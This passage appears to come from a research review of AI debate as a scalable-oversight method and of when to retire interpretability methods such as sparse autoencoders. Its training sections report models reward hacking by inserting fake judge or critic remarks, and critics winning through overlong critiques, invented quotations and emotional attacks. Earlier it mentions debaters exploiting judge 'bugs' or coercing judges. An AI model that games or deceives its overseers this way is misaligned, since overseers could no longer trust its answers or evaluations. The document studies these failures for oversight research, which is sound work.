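Here $B$ is any set of claims whose reversal would change the conclusion. In the example, each of the 66 claims has weight 1/17, so $\rho = 66/17 \approx 3.9$. If Bob picks claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, his chance of picking a false one is at least $1/\rho$. If the debate goes through $d$ levels, he reaches a false claim at the end with probability at least $1/\rho^d$.

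| What Alice says | False claims needed to overturn it | $\rho$ | Guaranteed chance of catching her after one level | After three similar levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 1,000 steps are true | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |

In the first row, 174 debates would be enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability after three levels, whereas checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

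The guarantee holds for each question separately. Bob's strategy works whatever Alice does, and an honest Alice with a stable argument wins whatever Bob does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they ran no experiments to test this.

Alice can be right and still lose if all her arguments are fragile. Ordinary mathematical proofs are fragile because one false step can ruin them. The rules can allow a higher $\rho$, but then the debate must be repeated more times. For 1,000 steps at a single level, about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of finding the error, and three such levels would require about three billion.

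Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better without learning more about how the judge thinks. If every level has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the final claims are all different, then to be right with a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$, Bob and the judge together have to examine at least

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

of those claims. In the example with 66 papers and three levels, that is about 53 for 95% reliability. This limit applies to any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, as all earlier theoretical work on debate does.

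### How much the judge has to read, and whether two debaters are necessary

Human time is expensive, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob writes the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, Alice's result for that operation and the two inputs to it. If there are $s$ operations, this takes

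$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or 23 for a million operations. If the answer depends on every part of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits, and a judge who reads at random and tolerates some errors can save only a few of them.

The paper's summary slightly overstates the result. It gives about 20 queries for a million-bit input however complex the problem is, but for a calculation of a trillion operations the formula gives 43, which is still very few. A more serious limitation is that the result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. In an obfuscated argument, Bob doesn't know the address of the error, and Brown-Cohen and his co-authors left open whether their result extends to debaters with limited power.

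It may also be possible to do without Bob. Cryptographers have long known how a single untrusted system can prove the result of a calculation to a much weaker checker, but their classic methods fail when the calculation relies on a black box such as human judgment. This was one reason to add a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) showed in *How to Avoid Debate* that a single system is enough if changing a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers would never change the result. The judge can then check a random sample, whose size grows with $1/\varepsilon$. They also cite a proof that a single system isn't always enough without some such condition.

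Chen and colleagues also argue that debate relies on doubtful assumptions, including that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. The theorems assume somewhat less, since they show that an honest debater would win, but they don't show that training will produce one.

This work makes it harder to show that debate still has a use of its own. Any calculation that meets Chen and colleagues' condition also has limited sensitivity in Li and colleagues' sense, so the single-system method is an alternative to debate for some of the questions that debate handles best. But the single-system method requires the whole calculation to be laid out in advance, whereas debaters can decide how to break up a question as they go.

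### Judges who are consistently wrong

In most of these proofs the judge can't be wrong, because the researchers define the correct answer as whatever follows from people's judgments of the smallest claims. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, a debater who is "honest" in this sense will repeat their mistake.

The caffeine example allows for people who disagree, but in 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if those people are wrong about some questions. Such errors are dangerous because a debater can look for them. A judge who is right about 99% of claims would do well on a test of randomly chosen claims, but Alice chooses how to break up her claim and can steer the debate towards the other 1%.

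Researchers have known about this difficulty from the start. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, training judges, or identifying the people who judge best. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) added that a debater might find something like a "bug" in the judge, or try to bribe or coerce the judge.

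According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce this risk. A jury's diversity matters more than its size. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of seven about 3%. If all seven share the same misconception, the majority is wrong whenever a single judge would be.

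### From a proof to a safety case

The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl, Irving and others, for an AI company's research agent, depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent remains honest while the company uses it, and that the company can tolerate some errors.

The proofs help support only the claim that good debaters are mostly honest. They do so only if the company has judges without exploitable errors, and questions whose arguments the debaters can either check or make stable.

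Whether training makes an agent good at debating is a separate matter. Irving and colleagues described a way it might fail, in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying and wins. An agent may also never try the strategies that would beat its current ones. The sketch therefore requires guarantees that training explores enough strategies, and it relies on continued training while the agent is in use to keep it honest.

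The weaker guarantees are more useful when some errors can be tolerated. If an agent produces thousands of results and a few false ones do little harm, honesty on average may be enough. It wouldn't be enough for an agent that could cause a catastrophe with one dishonest answer. Li and colleagues' protocol is better suited to that case because its guarantee covers each question, though the chance of missing a lie never quite reaches zero.

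### What the 2020 problem ruled out

Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments problem was a good reason to stop relying on the debate protocols that existed in 2020, but a weaker reason to give up on debate, since it didn't show that every protocol would fail. The doubly-efficient protocol appeared almost three years later, and prover-estimator debate another year and a half after that. Anyone who left the subject because of the problem, as some of OpenAI's researchers may have done, would have missed both.

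They would still have been right about how serious the problem was. Nobody has found a way for debaters with limited computing power to settle long, fragile arguments that they can't check themselves. Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that this would take a different kind of protocol, one that doesn't treat human judgment as a black box, so the case against using the existing approach for those arguments is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2020.

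How useful debate can still be depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which none of these proofs can establish. Questions with many independent pieces of evidence, such as whether a drug works, are good candidates. Software is more like a mathematical proof, because one wrong line can be enough to sabotage a program. Debate could help if the debaters can check every line themselves, but they may not be able to do that for a large program written by a more capable system.

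## Experiments on debate with human and AI judges

The proofs about debate don't show how well real judges follow an argument. Researchers have tested this with people and with AI models as judges. Most of these experiments use models that are already trained, but a few train models by debate. The results vary widely, and depend largely on whether the debaters can see information that the judge can't.

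### Debates about a hidden text

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts such as short stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others at New York University had people argue for different answers. Their first experiment used one round of argument and the next used two. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

The New York group continued its experiments in 2023, when Julian Michael and others ran debates in which judges could see the story only through passages that the debaters quoted. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when GPT-4 debated. A year later, Akbir Khan and others found that debate between AIs did help judges under similar conditions. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and human judges also did better with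 debate than with consultancy.

A debater who can quote a text the judge can't see may settle the question with one sentence from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. They take this as a sign that some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than checking it better.

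Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments, led by Zachary Kenton, included mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. According to Carro and colleagues, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

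Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat in some of these comparisons, because researchers made the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the AI judge in one earlier study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If there are two possible answers and the judge's trust doesn't depend on which one the consultant defends, this judge's accuracy is no better than chance (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%).

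### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and his co-authors avoided both problems by showing judges the whole task and having consultants defend their own answers. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few example grids. In consultancy, a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debate, the same model also played a critic that agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

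They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge who accepts everything. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + w + m}$$

where $h$ is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict, $w$ the number of times she wrongly gave it and $m$ the number of times she should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100, she is right 70% of the time. But her F1 is 140/170, or 0.82, for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so her macro-F1 is only 0.41.

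| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked the answer, consultancy | Judge checked the answer, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
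| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped on three of the five pairings. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge got a simpler prompt, mostly because consultancy improved. On all three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers (by 7 to 10 percentage points) and rejected about as many right ones as before. This is useful if the verdicts will serve as training rewards, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

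Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three successful pairings, judges who had read the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge or only slightly better. Judges in those two pairings also did much less checking of their own when they had a critic to read, as the last two columns show for correct verdicts.

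The evidence that the critic needs to be better than the judge is fairly good for such a small sample. The evidence that the judge's checking matters is weaker, because the same two pairings failed both conditions. A judge who copies the critic gets the critic's score, so she gains only if the critic is better than she is. Those two pairings would therefore be expected to show no gain even if checking made no difference. Testing whether it does would require a pairing in which the critic is clearly better but the judge doesn't check, and none of the five was like that. Checking would presumably matter more with a critic that was trying to mislead.

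### Debate or critique

In the full debates, the proposer and critic could respond to each other in a second round. Without that round, judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases and did about as well overall, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

That makes the method look more like a colleague's review than like debate. The critic is free to agree with the proposer, neither has to beat the other, and neither breaks a hard question into parts that a judge can settle. Earlier work had already shown that AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and computer code. A single critique is therefore the baseline that debate has to beat for judging finished answers. In these experiments, debate only tied with it while using more computation.

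On the programming problems, adding a second consultant that argued for its own answer did not produce the gains that the larger Qwen pair got from a critic, so a second opinion alone does not explain those gains.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies how to train models by debate, reached a similar result in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). It imitated training by having a model write many solutions and selecting those that the judge scored highest. With a critic, a solution's score is what remains after the most damaging critique, so the ideal choice is the solution $a$ that achieves

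$$\max_a \min_c J(a, c)$$

where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's confidence in solution $a$ after reading critique $c$. Suppose a wrong but polished solution scores 0.9 before any critique and a correct one scores 0.7. If the best critiques bring these down to 0.3 and 0.6, the critic changes the choice from the wrong solution to the correct one.

On programming problems, selecting harder for the judge's approval without a critic made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave no measurable improvement over an ordinary one. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

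The main experiments covered only 28 questions because generating the solutions, critiques and replies cost around $500 per question. With so few questions, Arcadia could have missed a small benefit from better critics. Arcadia also turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. As a result, critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which made judges suspicious.

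### Human judges and AI judges

In the programming and puzzle experiments, a judge could check a critic's claim by working through an example. Carro and colleagues chose claims that judges mostly can't check. The claims concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For instance, one debater said US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other said the policy had supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each had to defend the side it was given.

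The 507 human participants were divided among five conditions. In four of them, people read a debate; in the fifth, they questioned a consultant.

| What participants did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, then answered the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
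| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people) was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it probably overstates the benefit. This group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have tended to rise even if the debate had only made some people change their minds at random. Its final score was also just 9 points above that of the consultancy group, which seems to have had 80 people, and the standard error of that difference is almost 8 points.

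The other three groups make a real benefit more plausible. They started close to 50%, and all improved by 4 to 11 points after reading a debate. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate, whereas confidence after a debate was a useful signal of accuracy. Across the groups that answered the same question again, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

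The results for AI judges were less consistent. Without special instructions, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When models were told to start with a false belief about the topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%.

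Panels of AI judges didn't solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models. This fits the argument that a jury's diversity matters more than its size, though the mixed panels also had different personas, which may explain some of the improvement.

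### Why the results for AI judges differ

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives a judge information she lacks. Their AI judges probably knew most of the facts already, so debate had little to add. When judges got questions wrong, it was often because of the beliefs they had been told to hold. These judges also had conflicting instructions to stay true to the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons.

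How the debaters got their positions may matter as much. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic's decision to agree or disagree was itself evidence, because a capable model had made it after evaluating the answer. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to defend the false claim. In that setup, a judge who can't check the facts has little to judge by except how convincing each side sounds.

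The gap in ability between judge and debater explains less. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them. But Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are also closely related, and Elasky and colleagues found the largest gain with that pairing.

These explanations are hard to test by comparing the two studies because the studies differ in so many ways. To measure how much the format matters, an experiment could give the same judges the same factual claims, with debaters assigned to sides in one condition and a critic with no assigned side in another.

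### A protocol without opponents

Some researchers think the problem is that debaters compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues replaced the debaters with two consultants who start from different answers and work together to find out which is right. In each turn, the consultants look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads the exchange and decides.

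The researchers used difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at first. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B were the judges. Averaged over two pairs of consultants, three sets of questions and both judges, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 57.0% |
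| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger consultant's original answer | 64.6% |

Debate did badly here. Letting the debaters respond to each other made these weak judges less accurate than showing them two separate arguments. Random guessing would have scored 50%, since one of the two answers was always right.

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but this is little evidence of the judge's ability to oversee anything. The consultants almost always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. Using the stronger consultant's first answer, without any exchange, would have been slightly better on average, if one knew which consultant was stronger. With more capable judges, debate did a little better than disagreement resolution.

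Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants follow their instructions and reason in good faith, and they acknowledge that two consultants may agree on a wrong answer. Their method may well be better than debate for getting answers from honest systems that make mistakes. But debate is meant to expose a system that is trying to deceive the judge, and a protocol in which the judge accepts whatever the systems agree on gives no protection against such a system.

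### Training models by debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a language model to debate copies of itself about stories the judge could not read. They also trained the judge so that its confidence matched how often it was right, to avoid the earlier problem of a judge accepting almost any claim. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge became more accurate. Michael reported in his talk that debate was the only protocol they tested that showed a significant gain like this.

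The strongest evidence for training by debate comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which used mathematics problems that the judge could see in full. Its baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model writes solutions and is rewarded when an AI judge accepts them. This encourages reward hacking, where the model learns to fool the judge instead of solving the problem.

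The model being trained was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the debate version, the model also acted as a critic, writing a short critique of each solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

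At its best, the model trained by debate solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the baseline. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and this ceiling (2.1 of 4.7 points).

The larger difference came afterwards, when further training lowered the baseline model's accuracy even though its rewards kept rising. The model had learned to add fake remarks from the judge or the critic to its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge also became careless, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the model didn't pick up these habits, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the model's accuracy held up. This matters because, on tasks without known answers, developers couldn't tell when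 to stop training.

Some of the delay may have occurred because the solver had less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge. To keep debate stable, the researchers made each training step a quarter of its usual size, and only half of each batch trained the solver. This doesn't easily explain why even the solver's late solutions lacked the impersonations. The comparison rests on three baseline runs and four debate runs at one company.

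But debate created a new way to fool the judge. In early runs, critics learned to write very long critiques, which persuaded the judge, and soon won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also keeps critics from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge.

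Also in 2026, Wells and others saw this happen with smaller models and easier mathematics problems. Solutions became more accurate, and with a weak judge they improved more than under consultancy. Meanwhile, critics learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly believed them. In a version with two critiques, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. Wells and others ran each protocol only once. Kenton and colleagues stress that Wells's model had almost mastered the problems before training, so it had less to learn about mathematics.

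The training results also suggest that critique isn't always enough. Kenton and colleagues tried a fixed critic that didn't learn alongside the solver, and in preliminary runs it did no better than the baseline. Arcadia had found no benefit from improving the critic, but its method only selects among solutions to one question at a time. A model in training can discover a trick that works on every question, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. If these preliminary runs hold up, a fixed critic can't replace debate in training, even though a single critique is enough to judge a finished answer.

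Letting the solver reply to the critic also seems to help more when the judge is weak. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to 50 words, these replies kept its verdicts more accurate and led to better solutions. The replies made no difference with the normal judge.

The arguments the models learned to write are less reassuring. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused solvers of misreading the problem, and solvers answered in bold capitals. The same network plays both roles, so the training that improved its solutions also taught it these tactics. Buhl's safety case depends on good debaters being mostly honest, but in these runs the critics became persuasive by being dishonest. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned this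 only slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when that was its only task.

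## How to keep a method's remaining uses

A team can stop developing a method and still keep the useful part. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly in response to the disappointments with dictionaries. Most of these practices take little effort, but almost any of them can become an excuse for keeping a method that nobody needs.

### Describing what failed

Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary probes added nothing on average to five standard methods on 113 labelled tasks. Reporting the result in this detail, rather than saying that dictionaries failed at probing, lets readers see what the experiments left out, such as tasks for which nobody has labels. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves called their paper a single data point rather than a wholesale critique, and noted that probing is only a stand-in for general usefulness.

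Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create Wu and colleagues' steering benchmark, thinks the field as a whole was less careful. In his annotations to *Methodological disaster zone*, a song about interpretability that he posted in June 2026, he writes that people equated interpretability with dictionaries from about May 2024 to March 2025 and then turned against them very abruptly. He compares this to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are only good for cutting curves. He says most negative results carried little weight until influential supporters of dictionaries began to voice doubts. If he is right, the best protection against an overcorrection is to spread effort over several methods while one is still popular, so that the field has less to reverse if that method disappoints.

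Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recommends proceeding "claim by claim" instead of dismissing whole areas. He points out that neural networks and reinforcement learning were deeply unfashionable before they became central to AI. These examples are weak evidence, since he chose areas that recovered and left out those that people dismissed and never needed again. But his advice doesn't depend on them, because a claim about one task is easier to check than a verdict on a field.

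If each failure counts only against the exact task tested, supporters can explain away any number of failures. Smith and colleagues avoided this by also counting the overall shortage of successes against dictionaries. Other teams could do the same by reporting the result for the task first and then, separately, their guess about the method as a whole.

### Equal effort on the alternatives

A method may seem to have a remaining use only because nobody has tried hard with the alternatives. The dictionary probes that Kantamneni and colleagues first tested used only the last token of each prompt, and they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the baselines use the whole prompt too. A team that stopped after the second step would have reported a promising new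 use, though more than half of the wins would have been due to a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that researchers should put as much effort into improving the baselines as the method.

The comparison also has to account fairly for each method's overhead. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods don't, yet is judged against them. The work that survives is then whatever did well in that comparison, whether or not it helped anyone understand a model.

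The overhead of training a dictionary belongs in the comparison when someone is deciding which tool to build. But a researcher who downloads a finished dictionary avoids that overhead. It would help to report both the total overhead and the overhead of one more use, because a dictionary that wasn't worth building may still be worth using.

### Reusing a test and setting a trigger

When a method fails at a task, researchers can use that task to test later versions of the method. Smith and colleagues planned for this before they knew their result, and gave the example of Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment, which others had turned into one of the tests in SAEBench. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probing tasks on eight dictionary designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. This result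 is useful because the same designs had been getting better at reconstruction.

Such tests needn't be expensive. Potts says that he and his colleagues made their steering benchmark in a few months on a very small budget. Jørgensen and Hansen later reused its scoring, which helped correct the benchmark's original result on dictionaries. Potts adds that benchmarks help unfashionable ideas get considered, whereas without them popular groups get attention whatever they do. He also worries that they encourage people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones.

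A test is more useful if the team says beforehand what score would make it reconsider. Google DeepMind's team didn't say how much progress on dictionaries' core problems would bring it back to them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, made small changes to a standard design that lowered its reconstruction error and made its latents more consistent across training runs. One person could reasonably call that significant progress on a core problem, and another could object that nobody has yet shown it matters for a task. A team could avoid this argument by naming a test, a score and a number of training runs in advance, as long as the required improvement is larger than the test's noise.

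### Proxy tasks and how they drift

Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach to interpretability includes this kind of testing in every project. Researchers first choose a goal that matters for safety, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. They can't study future models, so they choose a proxy task on a current one, such as suppressing its evaluation awareness. They then ask whether success on the proxy task would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal. If it wouldn't, they need a different task. Nanda adds that an objective task helps researchers find things that are true, but these findings may be useless if the task has little to do with the goal.

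The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Suppose 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark contain an admission. This detector catches 90 of the 100 lies, while one that catches 70% of every kind of lie catches 70. Researchers who go by the score will keep the first detector. If only 5% of lies in real use contain an admission, it will catch 5% of them, when the second would have caught 70%.

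The team recommends looking continually for ways in which progress on the task could fail to bring progress on the goal, and changing the task when that happens. This is sensible but hard to do, because researchers use a proxy task when they can't measure the goal. They would at least get a warning from a second task that nobody optimises for. If scores keep rising on the first task but not on the second, the researchers are probably learning the quirks of the first.

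It also matters which number people optimise. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made sense to look for vectors that suppressed evaluation awareness. If the researchers had looked for vectors that caused the most misbehaviour, they could no longer have learned anything about the model from the misbehaviour rate. Jack Lindsey, who led that work, is wary of focusing on objective tasks during a project and uses them mainly as a final check. According to Google DeepMind, researchers on a project he supervised, about the "Assistant" character that chat models adopt, explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a testable direction in the activations. Google DeepMind's team tries to get a good signal within two weeks and recommends at most one extension, so it might have stopped that project too early. The team thinks Lindsey can explore more freely because he has unusually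 good judgement and early access to new models.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the pragmatic approach with the history of the telescope. Venetian senators valued Galileo's telescope because it could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Any proxy task chosen in 1609 would have been about ships. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo had been struggling with the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the post.

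Galileo also already had the telescope, so looking at the sky took almost no extra effort. His story is a better argument for keeping existing instruments available to curious people than for paying many people to build new ones. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

### Keeping dictionaries usable

Training a large set of dictionaries is expensive. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release, from 2024, used about a fifth of the computation that trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Potts estimates what it would cost to repeat this on rented chips that each perform about $10^{14}$ operations per second:

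$$\frac{0.2 \times 3.14 \times 10^{23}}{10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 175{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, that comes to between $210,000 and $350,000. This excludes the cost of running the language model to produce the activations and of storing about 20 pebibytes of them. The finished dictionaries are far smaller. If they have 500 billion parameters at four bytes each, they take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

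Keeping only the training code wouldn't be enough. Nelson and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries. Someone who retrains a dictionary may then be unable to find the latent that an earlier paper described, and so can't check the paper's claims about it.

Retraining may still be good enough for a new use, and cheaper than Potts's figures suggest. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary doesn't always need a very large collection of activations to work well, though according to its subtitle this doesn't guarantee reproducible latents. Smith and colleagues had asked for this kind of research, thinking that somewhat worse dictionaries might be worth accepting for a much lower initial cost.

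Some of a dictionary's value comes from the tools for describing its latents. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing were more likely to end in a full stop. An ordinary probe could also have shown them this, but the latent was quicker to use because the website Neuronpedia already provided tools for describing it. If nobody maintained such tools, much of this advantage would disappear.

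How long a dictionary stays useful depends on what it is used for. A dictionary for studying one model's activations is of little use once people stop caring about that model. But as Smith and colleagues point out, researchers can use an old model and its dictionary to look for problems in data before they train something on a newer model. A team with limited time should therefore prioritize maintaining one good dictionary for examining data over a complete set for a model nobody uses.

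### Checks before use

Some failures are easy to predict. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. The researchers then had the phrase "living room" translated into 15 languages, and the latent was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French. Anyone who planned to use the latent on French text could have done this check in minutes.

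Steering vectors and debate allow similar checks. A researcher can measure how well the training differences agree before using a steering vector. Before using debate to judge answers, a team can use questions with known answers to check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Because these checks make mistakes too, a team should estimate how much they help. Suppose 30 of 100 proposed uses would fail, and a check flags 24 of those along with 14 of the 70 that would have worked. Of the 62 uses that pass, only 6 fail, so the failure rate drops from 30% to about 10%, but the team loses 14 good uses. The check is worthwhile if a failure has serious consequences, as it might in an audit, but not if trying the method takes five minutes.

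### Reasons to let a method go

Almost any method can seem useful for something if its supporters try enough uses. If they try 20, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to work by luck, the chance that at least one seems to work is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A use found this way should succeed again on new data before anyone spends resources on preserving it.

A method may have a real niche and still not be worth the money. Smith and colleagues warned that even several successful applications might not justify the cost of training and research. Complicated methods also keep requiring work after researchers have developed them. Google DeepMind notes that every extra layer of complexity adds settings to choose, code and places for bugs, and that people won't use a tool that is too complicated. People who maintain one method also have less time to learn about others, which is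 a serious problem in a small field.

Then there is the chance that something simpler will soon do the same job, as happened when a newer version of Gemini learned more from examples in its prompt. Suppose a method saves $20,000 in its first year, and each year there is a 50% chance that a cheaper tool replaces it. The expected total saving is

$$20{,}000 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \cdots) = 40{,}000$$

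Spending $50,000 to save this use would lose money, even though the use is real.

Potts, despite his enthusiasm for interpretability, conceded in August 2025 that he had no examples of its success in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without examining the model's activations. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams testing its behaviour, but would also invest in interpretability for the long term. Anthropic published its steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the next month, so a method's lack of successes so far can be a poor guide to its future use. But the steering vectors in that experiment take minutes to make, so it gives little reason to preserve a method that takes far more work to maintain.

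These arguments are strongest against paying people to keep developing a disappointing method, and they hardly count against storing finished dictionaries with good instructions. Most of the difficult decisions involve cases in between, where someone has to spend a few days a year keeping the code working.

### A decision record

A team can write down most of these choices on one page. The record below is an example for a team that is about to stop its research on dictionaries. The team and all the numbers are hypothetical.

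| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Stop designing new dictionaries on 1 July. Four of our five researchers move to other projects. |
| Claim tested | A probe using 20 latents detects harmful requests in unfamiliar wording better than a linear probe does, in our current chat model. |
| Result | False. Average AUROC over five training runs was 0.95 for the dictionary and 0.99 for the linear probe. We spent two weeks improving each. |
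| Not tested | Discovery tasks, tasks without labels, and other models. |
| Use kept | Finding accidental patterns in datasets before we train classifiers on them. This saved about three days on each of eight datasets last year, compared with reading samples by hand. |
| Cost of keeping it | Two terabytes of storage and one day of work a month. We will not train dictionaries for new models. |
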